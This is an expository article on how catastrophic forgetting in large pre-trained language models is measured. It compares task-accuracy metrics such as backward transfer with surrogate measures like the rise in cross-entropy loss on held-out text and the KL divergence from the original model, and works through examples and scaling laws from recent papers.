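# Measuring catastrophic forgetting in large pre-trained models: surrogate losses and task accuracy

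## Catastrophic forgetting and the two ways of measuring it

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose what it learned earlier, often abruptly, when it trains on something new. Researchers first described it at the end of the 1980s in very small networks. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) lists later reports of it in image classification, deep reinforcement learning and large language models. For example, a company might train a capable general language model on legal documents and make it worse at arithmetic, perhaps without noticing.

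Researchers measure catastrophic forgetting in two main ways. They can test the model on tasks it could do before and see how far its accuracy has fallen, or they can measure how much its loss, the error in its predictions, has risen on ordinary text. Measuring the loss takes little compute and doesn't require a list of tasks. But hardly anyone uses a language model because it predicts ordinary text well, so the loss is a surrogate, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters.

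### Training, and training again

A large language model is first pre-trained on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Later stages mostly adjust the same weights, the numbers in the network that store what it has learned. Fine-tuning continues the training on a specific dataset, which *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier et al., 2025) describes as orders of magnitude smaller than the pre-training data and typically from a single domain. Continued pre-training still teaches the model to predict the next token, but on a large body of text in a new field or language. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen et al., 2026) does this with legal text and with German. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called a reward,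 and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Low-rank adapters make fine-tuning less resource-intensive by leaving the original weights alone and training small matrices added to them. The model can still forget, because it runs on the sum of the original and added weights. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) switched a model of 205 million parameters from training on general web text to training on mathematics. The adapters learned less of the mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning did and forgot more of the general text.

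"Further training" covers all of these, and "the original model" means the model just before the further training whose damage is being measured.

### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over all the tokens in the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats per token (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The loss on a single token is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy loss, so it gives the same information on another scale. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing.

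KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) needs no correct answer, because it compares two probability distributions with each other:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are equal and positive otherwise. When measuring forgetting, $P$ is usually the original model's next-token distribution and $Q$ is the further-trained model's.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text is "The capital of France is Paris". The original model gives Paris a probability of 0.8, Lyon 0.1 and Nice 0.1. After further training, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

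| | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy at this token | 0.22 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Perplexity | 1.25 | 2 |
| Most probable token | Paris | Paris |

The loss has risen by 0.47 nats. The KL divergence from the original model's distribution to the new one is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.1)$, or about 0.24. Swapping the two models gives about 0.32, so the direction matters. A quiz that takes the most probable token as the model's answer would show no change.

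### From addition sums to lists of tasks

Neural network researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning, since both use the same weights, but they hoped the disturbance would be mild. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

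McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it trains on new material. Their network learned 17 single-digit sums involving a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then trained on the 17 corresponding sums for two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five trials on the new ones. Five trials later they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none right. In the human experiment used for comparison, volunteers paired nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives and then with another, and they forgot the first pairs gradually. The network's forgetting was called "catastrophic" because of this contrast. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, also found that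 networks rapidly lost well-learned material as they learned new material.

According to French, these studies tested for forgetting by feeding each old input back into the network and comparing the output with the answer it had originally learned. A pattern counted as forgotten if any output unit was off by more than 0.5. Hetherington and Seidenberg soon proposed measuring "savings" instead, the time the network needed to relearn the old material. Some networks that had apparently lost everything relearned it very quickly, though later work found that this was not always so. Researchers have therefore worried since the field's early years that a network may answer wrongly and still retain some of what it learned.

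The research area that grew out of this, continual learning, settled on accuracy over a known sequence of tasks. A standard exercise takes a collection of handwritten digits and splits it into five tasks of two digits each, which the network learns one after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, wrote the bookkeeping down in a form that researchers still use. There are $T$ tasks, each with its own test set. After every task the researcher tests the network on all $T$ of them, and $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Two summaries follow:

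$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i}\qquad\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

ACC is the average accuracy across all tasks at the end of the sequence. BWT (backward transfer) is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between when the network had just learned it and the end of the sequence. A large negative BWT is catastrophic forgetting. In one test, each of the 20 tasks used digits rotated by a different angle. An ordinary network that saw each task's data once finished with an ACC of 0.53 and a BWT of −0.08. With five passes through each task's data, ACC was 0.43 and BWT was −0.40.

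A separate measure of change is necessary because average accuracy doesn't distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn a new one. In an extreme example from Van de Ven and colleagues, a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network that kept the old task perfectly and learned nothing new. A measure closely related to BWT subtracts the final accuracy on each task from the best accuracy the network ever had on it. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) calls this measure average forgetting.

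(A warning about the term. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, who compare answers question by question because averages let gains hide losses, use "backward transfer" for the share of questions that go from wrong to right. In that sense it can never be negative, and a model can show plenty of it while forgetting plenty too.)

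These measures still work on language models when the researcher controls the sequence of training datasets. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on one dataset after another and found a BWT of −18.5% for the ordinary method and −4.3% for its own. It also traced the damage to a particular step. Under the ordinary method, training on medical exam questions lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems by 32.5 points.

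### Why a list of tasks is not enough

All of this needs a list of earlier tasks and a test set for each, and pre-training provides neither. Its only explicit task is to predict the next token, and the abilities people care about, such as translating or recalling who was president, are by-products that nobody listed in advance. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) contrasts this with older image classifiers, which were trained on labelled datasets of modest size. After fine-tuning such a classifier, one could go back to the original dataset and count the errors. A model that has learned from millions or billions of unlabelled examples has no comparable list of what it learned, so the paper concludes that one cannot say exactly what it forgot.

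Researchers can draw up their own list of abilities to test, but it is hard to know when the list is long enough. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts the behaviour of language models into fourteen kinds of capability. Seven of these, including tool use and faithfulness to a source, appear in none of the thirteen earlier studies of forgetting that the paper compares. Its own test suite draws on 28 benchmarks and about 19,300 test items. One of its results shows how a short list can miss forgetting. After training on legal data, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters was slightly better on a standard knowledge test (+0.4%) and on a test of following instructions (+0.7%), but its robustness across languages had fallen by 16.4%.

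The other obstacle is access to the pre-training data. The developers of most models with downloadable weights have not published it, as Marek and colleagues note, so outsiders usually cannot even search it for tasks.

A loss avoids much of this. The researcher measures the loss of both versions of the model on general text that the model did not train on, then takes the difference. No one has to decide which abilities matter or grade answers. Bethune and colleagues use the loss on pre-training data "as a proxy of general knowledge" and treat its rise as forgetting, in a study designed around 1,500 fine-tuning runs. Few groups could probably run that many models through 28 benchmarks. Bethune and colleagues could use text from the original source because they had pre-trained the models themselves. The pre-training data for Qwen models are unavailable, so *Replay on Demand* had to substitute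 data from another developer's model. Closed data are therefore a problem for the loss too, though a smaller one.

Surrogate losses have more than convenience in their favour. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that decades of research have produced no unified definition of forgetting. Some researchers mean falling performance on earlier tasks, and others mean drift in the model's weights or behaviour. Sanati and colleagues want to separate forgetting from task success, because a learner can lose relevant knowledge without any immediate change in performance. On that view, accuracy is not the gold standard. But anyone deciding whether a further-trained model is still fit for its old uses surely needs to know what it can do, and a loss is useful to them if it predicts that.

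### Two things called a surrogate loss

The phrase "surrogate loss" has an older meaning in this literature, and the two are easy to confuse. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, were dealing with a network that learns one task after another and no longer has access to the loss on the earlier ones. They added a penalty to the training objective to stand in for what was missing:

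$$\tilde{L}=L_{\text{new}}+c\sum_k \Omega_k\left(\tilde{\theta}_k-\theta_k\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is a weight, $\tilde{\theta}_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\Omega_k$ is the weight's importance. For each earlier task, the method calculates how much the changes to that weight reduced the loss, divides by the square of the distance the weight moved (plus a small constant to prevent division by zero), and adds up the results. A weight that brought a large improvement through a small movement therefore gets a larger penalty for moving again. The sum on the right is the surrogate loss, which is meant to protect old abilities during training. To check whether it did, Zenke and colleagues tested accuracy on the earlier tasks, using the same pairs of handwritten digits.

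A surrogate loss used as a measurement is computed on the model after further training and does not prevent forgetting. Whether it can replace the accuracy test that Zenke and colleagues still ran is an open question.

A rise in loss can be used both to guide training and to measure forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and colleagues use the rise in loss on old examples to choose which of them go back into the training batch, and the rise in loss on held-out general text to measure forgetting. Because the training tries to keep a very similar quantity low, a small rise on the held-out text is weaker evidence that the model has forgotten little, and a different kind of check is useful. They also ran multiple-choice tests of the model's capabilities.

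A loss that has not risen does not guarantee that a model has kept its earlier abilities. The argument for trusting the loss, as Marek and colleagues put it, is that if a model's outputs on its earlier data have not changed, its performance on any task that overlaps with those data should not change either. That seems right, but a loss measurement cannot show that the outputs are unchanged. The average can stay level while some predictions improve and others get worse, and a sample of general text may barely test the ability that someone cares about.

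## Forgetting as a rise in loss on held-out text

Loss forgetting is the rise in cross-entropy loss, on general text that neither model trained on, from the original model to the further-trained one. If $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta$ is the further-trained one, and $L_\theta(D)$ is the average loss of $\theta$ on a collection of text $D$, then

$$F(\theta)=L_{\theta}(D)-L_{\theta_0}(D)$$

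A rise of $F$ nats per token multiplies the typical probability of the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean) by $e^{-F}$. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, measured the rise on about a million tokens of web text for 14 pairs of models. Five of the pairs give an idea of the range:

| Original model | Further training | Rise in loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token, relative to the original model |
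|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Following instructions | 0.050 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 0.135 | 87% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Following instructions | 0.354 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.485 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mathematics | 0.796 | 45% |

The Qwen2.5 rows are comparable with one another, but the OLMo-2 row is on a slightly different scale. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a token covers a different amount of text in each. Han, Song and Park (2026) ran into this problem when they compared four families in *A Deafening Silence*. OLMo's loss per token looked similar on Korean (2.59 nats) and English (2.46 nats), but per byte of text, its Korean loss was 1.93 times its English loss, the highest ratio of the four.

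### Averaging over several sources

General text usually comes from several sources, and the losses on them can be combined in more than one way. Han and colleagues calculate the rise in loss for each domain and take the plain average. They leave out the domain the model is now training on, since the loss there should fall. But the loss can also fall in other domains, and in a plain average those falls offset rises elsewhere.

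In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and colleagues use a variant that prevents this:

$$F_{\text{val}}(\theta)=\sum_{o} w_o\,\max\bigl(0,\;L_{\theta}(o)-L_{\theta_0}(o)\bigr)$$

Here $o$ is one source of text and $w_o$ is its share of the corpus. Loss forgetting is the average rise in loss across sources, weighted by share, with any fall counted as zero. Suppose web pages make up 60% of the corpus, code 30% and mathematics 10%. After further training, the loss has risen by 0.10 nats on web pages, fallen by 0.20 on code and stayed level on mathematics. The ordinary weighted average is $0.6\times0.10-0.3\times0.20=0$, so the model seems to have forgotten nothing. With the fall counted as zero, loss forgetting is 0.06 nats.

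The zeroing stops gains from cancelling losses only between sources. If the model gets worse at predicting medical web pages and better at predicting sports pages, the two changes still cancel within "web pages". The total also weights each source by its share of the corpus, so a rise of one nat on a source that makes up 1% of the corpus adds only 0.01 nats. Thede and colleagues keep an unweighted average alongside the main figure to show how widespread the forgetting is.

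### Why researchers use it

The measure takes little compute. Yang's measurements on all 14 pairs took about 13.5 hours on an A100 GPU, including the time spent fitting corrections to the models' predictions, which was the paper's main subject.

The loss also picks up small changes. The last stage of OLMo-2 1B's own pre-training raised its loss on Yang's web text by 0.012 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. A change of that size would be hard to see in a benchmark score, because on a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The loss also changes a little whenever the probability of a correct token changes a little, while a multiple-choice score changes only when the model's top-ranked answer to a question changes.

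Measuring loss on held-out text still depends on which text is chosen, even though it requires no choice of tasks. If the text contains no Korean, the loss can't show that a model has forgotten Korean. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method, which can only detect and repair forgetting of material that appears in the text they have.

Nats are hard to interpret, so some researchers convert the rise in loss into an equivalent amount of lost pre-training. The result is still a measure of loss, but it is easier to picture. In Marek and colleagues' work, a "compute multiplier" of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts general text as well as the original model would have after pre-training on 10% fewer tokens. Bethune and colleagues find that their smaller models lose up to 80% of the progress made in pre-training when they are fine-tuned on arXiv papers.

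### A law for the rise in loss

The study by Bethune and colleagues is probably the best demonstration of what such a smooth measure allows. They pre-trained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on RedPajamaV2, a large collection of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 domains of the Pile, an open text collection that includes arXiv papers, Enron emails, GitHub code and Wikipedia. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. In some runs they also mixed in pre-training data, a form of replay, at up to 5% of the training mix.

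Each run eventually overfits: the loss on held-out text from the new domain falls, reaches a minimum and rises again. Bethune and colleagues took their measurements at the minimum. For each domain, they fitted this law:

$$L_{\text{pt}}=L^{0}_{\text{pt}}+A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\,\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)\,N\bigr)^{\alpha}}+E$$

$L^{0}_{\text{pt}}$ and $L_{\text{pt}}$ are the losses on held-out pre-training text before and after fine-tuning, so the last two terms together give the rise in loss, or loss forgetting. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and $p$ is the injected fraction. The other five letters are constants that vary by domain.

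Larger models forget less, but larger fine-tuning sets cause more forgetting because the model takes more steps to reach the minimum and its weights drift further. In the formula, injecting pre-training data has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$.

For arXiv papers the fitted constants are $\alpha=0.74$, $\beta=0.30$, $A=1523$, $B=544$ and $E=0.06$. Take the model with 334 million parameters and a fine-tuning set of 9 million tokens. Without injection,

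$$1523\times\frac{(9\times10^{6})^{0.30}}{(334\times10^{6})^{0.74}}+0.06\;\approx\;0.09+0.06\;=\;0.15\text{ nats}$$

With 1% injection, $1+Bp$ is 6.44. Raised to the power 0.74 this is about 4, so the first term shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02 and the total is 0.08 nats. ($N$ and $D_{\text{ft}}$ have to be plain counts. In millions, the same constants would give a rise of about 40 nats, whereas a model guessing evenly among all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary has a loss of only 10.4.)

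The same calculation for other cases gives quite different results:

| Model and fine-tuning set | Predicted rise, no injection | Predicted rise, 1% injection |
|---|---|---|
| 334M parameters, 9M tokens of arXiv papers | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 41M parameters, 30M tokens of arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 41M parameters, 30M tokens of DM Mathematics | 1.82 | 0.12 |

DM Mathematics is a set of computer-generated mathematics problems that look very little like web text. A rise of 1.82 nats is very large, but consistent with the plots in an earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Finetuning and Forgetting in LLMs* (2025). In those plots, the axis for the loss on pre-training text extends to 5 nats for DM Mathematics, compared with 3.2 for Wikipedia.

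Bethune and colleagues' main finding is that 1% of pre-training data is enough to prevent forgetting, with almost no harm to learning the new domain. In one run this took only about 600,000 tokens of pre-training text. "Prevent" is a bit strong for the second row of the table, where about a third of the rise in loss remains. The constant $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, accounts for most of the remaining rise in the first row and about half of it in the third. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Pre-training ended with very small changes, and fine-tuning went back to larger ones, which undoes some of the benefit of the small ones. They expect this to happen even when all the data are pre-training data. If they are right, about 0.05 nats of the measured forgetting is not caused by the new domain.

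The law's average error is 0.49% of the whole loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. For losses of 2.5 to 3 nats, that is an error of 0.012 to 0.015 nats. This is small compared with a rise of 0.15 nats, but it is more than half of the 0.02-nat gap between the injected arXiv run and $E$. Even without the starting loss $L^0_{\text{pt}}$, the law has an error of only 1.05%, so a low percentage error is not hard to reach here.

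Predicting runs left out of the fit is a harder test of the law. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only to models of up to 334 million parameters and fine-tuning sets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the loss of the larger models on the larger sets with an error of 0.83%. Extrapolating from small runs saves considerable compute, since the 334-million-parameter model reaches its minimum on 3 million tokens in under half an hour on four GPUs, while the largest model can take seven hours on eight.

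The rise in loss is highly predictable, at least for models of this size. Bethune and colleagues use the loss as a proxy for general knowledge, reasoning that a model must have such knowledge to predict a diverse enough pre-training set well. They don't test this assumption. They report only losses, with no scores on question answering, reasoning or any other task, so their law can predict that a model's loss will rise by 0.15 nats but not whether its users would notice.

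### Learning and forgetting as two losses

A fine-tuned model can show little loss forgetting just because it has learned little. Researchers therefore often plot forgetting against learning, and several papers from 2026 measure both with a loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tune the same original model many times with different settings. They plot each run as a point, with the loss on the fine-tuning data on one axis and the loss on pre-training data on the other. The best points form a frontier, which shows the least forgetting for each amount of learning. One original model is easier to adapt than another if its frontier is lower.

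Watts and colleagues used this measure to compare pre-training with the standard optimizer, AdamW, and with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which favors weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. They pre-trained models of 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pre-training loss rose by about 0.5 nats for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, which is 80% less forgetting. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models did no better than the AdamW models, and sometimes slightly worse.

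For a model with a billion parameters, Watts and colleagues instead measured forgetting as the drop in average score on a set of benchmarks. They don't explain the change, but models of 60 million parameters probably score too low on most benchmarks for their scores to fall much. In this experiment they used SAM only in a late stage of pre-training. It reduced the drop by 31% after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% on another and 35% on instruction data, but it did not help with music data. In the small models, music was one of the two datasets where SAM had reduced loss forgetting the most. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this discrepancy to the choice of measure, but an improvement on one measure doesn't guarantee an improvement on the other.

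### Why the choice of text matters

Watts and colleagues start from an approximation that also explains why it matters which text a researcher holds out. Let $\Delta$ be the change that further training makes to the weights. If the change is small, the rise in loss on a given text is approximately

$$L(\theta_0+\Delta)-L(\theta_0)\;\approx\; g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

The gradient vector $g$ holds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight at the original model. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around that point. The first term is proportional to the size of the change in the weights, and the second to its square.

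Native text is held-out text from the original model's own pre-training data. Pre-training consisted of pushing down the loss on exactly this kind of text, so by the end the slopes are close to zero and only the second term is left. Near a minimum the loss curves upward, so the rise is positive whichever way the weights move. If they move half as far, the rise is a quarter as large. (Zenke and colleagues' penalty on moving important weights has the same shape.)

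When the pre-training data are closed, researchers use proxy text from another corpus. The original model was not trained to a minimum on this text, so the slopes of the loss needn't be zero and the first term stays. As a result, the loss on proxy text can fall because the model is learning to fit the proxy, as Thede and colleagues note in their appendix.

A model with a single weight can show this. Suppose its loss has curvature 100 on both texts, with slope 0 on native text and −2 on proxy text. If further training changes the weight by $\delta$, the loss rises by $50\delta^2$ on native text and $-2\delta+50\delta^2$ on proxy text.

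| Change in the weight | Rise on native text | Rise on proxy text |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| +0.01 | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| +0.02 | 0.020 | −0.020 |

Changes of −0.02 and +0.02 raise the loss on native text by the same amount. On proxy text, one of them raises the loss three times as much as it does on native text, and the other lowers it.

KL divergence leads to the same conclusion without assuming that the change is small. The cross-entropy loss on a text has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and the other is the KL divergence from the text's true distribution $q$ to the model's predictions. The first part is the same for both models and cancels out, which leaves, per token,

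$$F(\theta)=D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\theta})-D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})$$

KL divergence is never negative, so the loss can fall by at most $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})$, the original model's distance from the text. This distance should be fairly small for native text but may be much larger for a proxy corpus.

An experiment by Marek and colleagues suggests that loss on held-out text can miss forgetting when the text comes from another model's pre-training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pre-training data are closed, so for replay they mixed in pre-training data from a different model, OLMo 3, and trained on it by ordinary next-token prediction. The model then did worse on three tests of science and general knowledge than it did without replay. They don't report the loss on the OLMo text, but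 it almost certainly fell, because the model was trained on that text. Someone measuring forgetting by the loss on held-out text from the same source would probably have concluded that the replay was working.

Native text also has problems as a test of forgetting. Yang found a 0.012-nat rise at the end of OLMo-2's pre-training, which suggests that the finished model is not quite at a minimum on ordinary web text. Instruction-tuned models are further from a minimum. Instruction tuning raises OLMo-2 7B's loss on web text by 0.354 nats. If a study starts from the instruction-tuned model, later training could reverse some of that increase, and the measured forgetting could be negative even on native text.

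The approximation also becomes less accurate when the weights change a lot. Watts and colleagues compared the curvature term with the measured loss in models of 60 million parameters fine-tuned on code. The term was accurate when the fine-tuning learning rate was low, but it usually overestimated the loss at higher rates and in models with longer pre-training. It therefore works better as a rough upper limit on the rise in loss than as an exact prediction.

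It is hard to tell in advance how badly a proxy fits. Thede and colleagues used text from Nemotron's pre-training data for both Nemotron and Qwen models. On this text, the original Nemotron's loss was between 0.81 and 0.90 nats per token, while the original 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's was about 1.02. They take this as a sign that Qwen is further from a minimum on this text, and suggest the poor fit as one reason why loss and task scores agreed less well for Qwen. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison supports it only weakly because the two models have different tokenizers, which can make per-token losses misleading, as Han and colleagues found with Korean.

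Thede and colleagues set falls in loss to zero, which stops a better fit to one source from hiding damage in another. This doesn't remove the problem, since a source whose loss fell because the model learned to fit it still counts as perfectly retained. The first-order term disappears only if the researcher compares the new model's predictions with the original model's instead of with the text, because no model can match the original's predictions better than the original does.

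## Forgetting as distance from the original model's predictions

Researchers can also measure forgetting by comparing the further-trained model's predictions directly with the original model's, without checking either against the true text. They treat any difference as forgetting. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, argued that this was the most appropriate way to quantify forgetting.

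The measure is the usual cross-entropy loss with a different target. At each position the new model has to match what the original model predicted, whether or not that was the token that came next. With $p_0$ for the original model's distribution and $p_\theta$ for the new model's,

$$L_f=-\sum_i p_0(i)\ln p_\theta(i)=H(p_0)+D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_0)=-\sum_i p_0(i)\ln p_0(i)$ measures the uncertainty in the original model's predictions. In the earlier example with Paris, Lyon and Nice, $L_f$ is 0.64 nats before further training and 0.88 after it. The starting value is the entropy, which is above zero because the original model doesn't put all its probability on one city. The rise of 0.24 nats is the KL divergence, so only the rise measures forgetting.

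Kalajdzievski's description also fits a version of the loss whose target is only the original model's top token. Unlike the loss with the full distribution as its target, this version can fall below its starting value during further training, because the new model may become more confident in the original's first choice.

Kalajdzievski gives three reasons for preferring this measure to the ordinary loss. First, the original model may have predicted the text badly, in which case it had little to forget and both models' losses are similarly poor. Second, gains on one part of the text can hide losses on another. In one test, accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the new model gave the original's answer to just 67.2% of the questions. Third, the original model may have given the true next token a low probability. Suppose it gave the true token a probability of 0.02 and the most likely token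 0.70, and further training leaves the first at 0.02 but cuts the second to 0.30. The ordinary loss doesn't change, even though the prediction has changed a lot.

The first reason also applies against the new measure. If the original model predicted a text badly, a model that learns to predict it well must move away from the original's predictions, and the measure will count that improvement as forgetting.

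### A straight line between learning and forgetting

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on two datasets, using low-rank adapters of six sizes. The first dataset was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the second was 100 news articles from September 2023, too recent to be in Llama 2's training data. Kalajdzievski trained for 260 updates in each run and measured forgetting on text from Wikipedia.

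On both datasets, forgetting was close to a straight-line function of the fine-tuning loss:

$$L_f\approx -c\,L_{\text{ft}}+s$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so when the fine-tuning loss fell by 0.1 nats, $L_f$ rose by about 0.17 and 0.11 nats respectively. The line had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.945 on OpenOrca and 0.974 on the news articles. Kalajdzievski concluded that a given amount of learning brings a given amount of forgetting, and that neither stopping early nor changing the size of the adapter avoids it.

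These $R^2$ values are less impressive than they look, because the points come from following the same few runs through training, during which one quantity mostly falls and the other mostly rises. Almost any two such quantities will correlate strongly. An appendix to the paper applies the OpenOrca line to other training methods, such as updating only the top three layers of the model, which is a harder test. There the $R^2$ was 0.185, and the line underestimated forgetting for two of the methods. A formula based on the number of trained weights and the number of updates did much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.871. So how far a model moves from its old predictions depends on the training method as well as on how much the model has learned.

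### Measuring on the original model's own text

The distance between two models' predictions, like a loss, depends on the text used to measure it, and Kalajdzievski measured it only on encyclopedia articles. Ideally, the measurement would cover all possible texts, each weighted by how likely the original model is to generate it.

Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, show how to estimate this. If $p_0(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives to a whole text $x$, then

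$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\bigl[\ln p_0(x)-\ln p_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}$ means an average over texts drawn from the original model. To get such texts, the researcher gives the original model only the marker that begins a document and lets it generate text. Both models then assign each text a log-probability, and the average difference estimates the KL divergence without requiring the pre-training data.

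On text generated by the original model, the ordinary rise in loss equals the distance from the original model, because the original model's own distance from the text's distribution is zero. Marek and colleagues likewise point out that training on such text with either next-token prediction or a token-by-token KL penalty amounts, on average, to keeping the KL divergence over whole texts low. Apart from sampling noise, using this text also removes the difficulty with proxy text.

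The estimate is unbiased only if the texts are sampled from the model's exact probabilities. Bansal and Sanghavi used a common sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens, which together hold about 5% of the probability at each step. Also, a chat model normally responds to a user's question, so texts it generates without a prompt may not be very representative. One of their two models was a reasoning model, and its texts did resemble its usual output in one respect, since they often contained the "Wait" with which such models begin to correct themselves.

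Bansal and Sanghavi used these texts for training, as a form of replay. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics and averaged its scores on four groups of older tasks:

| | Older tasks (average) | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With replay of real pre-training data | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| With the model's own texts | 28.2 | 29.3 |

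Surprisingly, the model's own texts worked better than its real pre-training data. Nearly all of the gap on the older tasks comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the model scored 23.2 with its own texts and 10.7 with the real data. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that real pre-training data may be too noisy and varied to work well for this purpose. The experiment supports the idea that keeping a model near its old predictions protects its abilities. But they don't report the KL divergence, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy a model loses per nat.

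The KL divergence can be computed in either direction. The formulas above put the original model first, which is usually called forward KL, and average over its outputs. Forward KL is large when the new model assigns low probability to outputs that were likely under the original, which is a fair description of forgetting. Reverse KL puts the new model first and is large when it produces outputs that were very unlikely under the original. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures drift with reverse KL. The new model answers a set of prompts, both models score its answers, and the paper reports the result in nats per answer and per token.

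### Measuring only on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much accuracy it lost on other tasks. This measurement requires no text that represents the model's old abilities, so if the finding holds generally, developers could monitor forgetting during training with the data they already have.

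They were trying to explain why reinforcement learning damages a model less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct dozens of times, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks:

- HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene
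- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
- MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects
- IFEval, on following instructions that a program can check
- WinoGrande, on working out what an ambiguous word refers to
- HumanEval, on writing short programs

Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

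Training a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a toy version. They trained a small network on 500 pictures each of handwritten digits and clothing, then continued training it on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing. The network only had to get odd or even right for each digit, so any even label counted as correct for a picture of a 4. Many different sets of predictions were therefore perfect, and some were much further than others from the network's earlier predictions.

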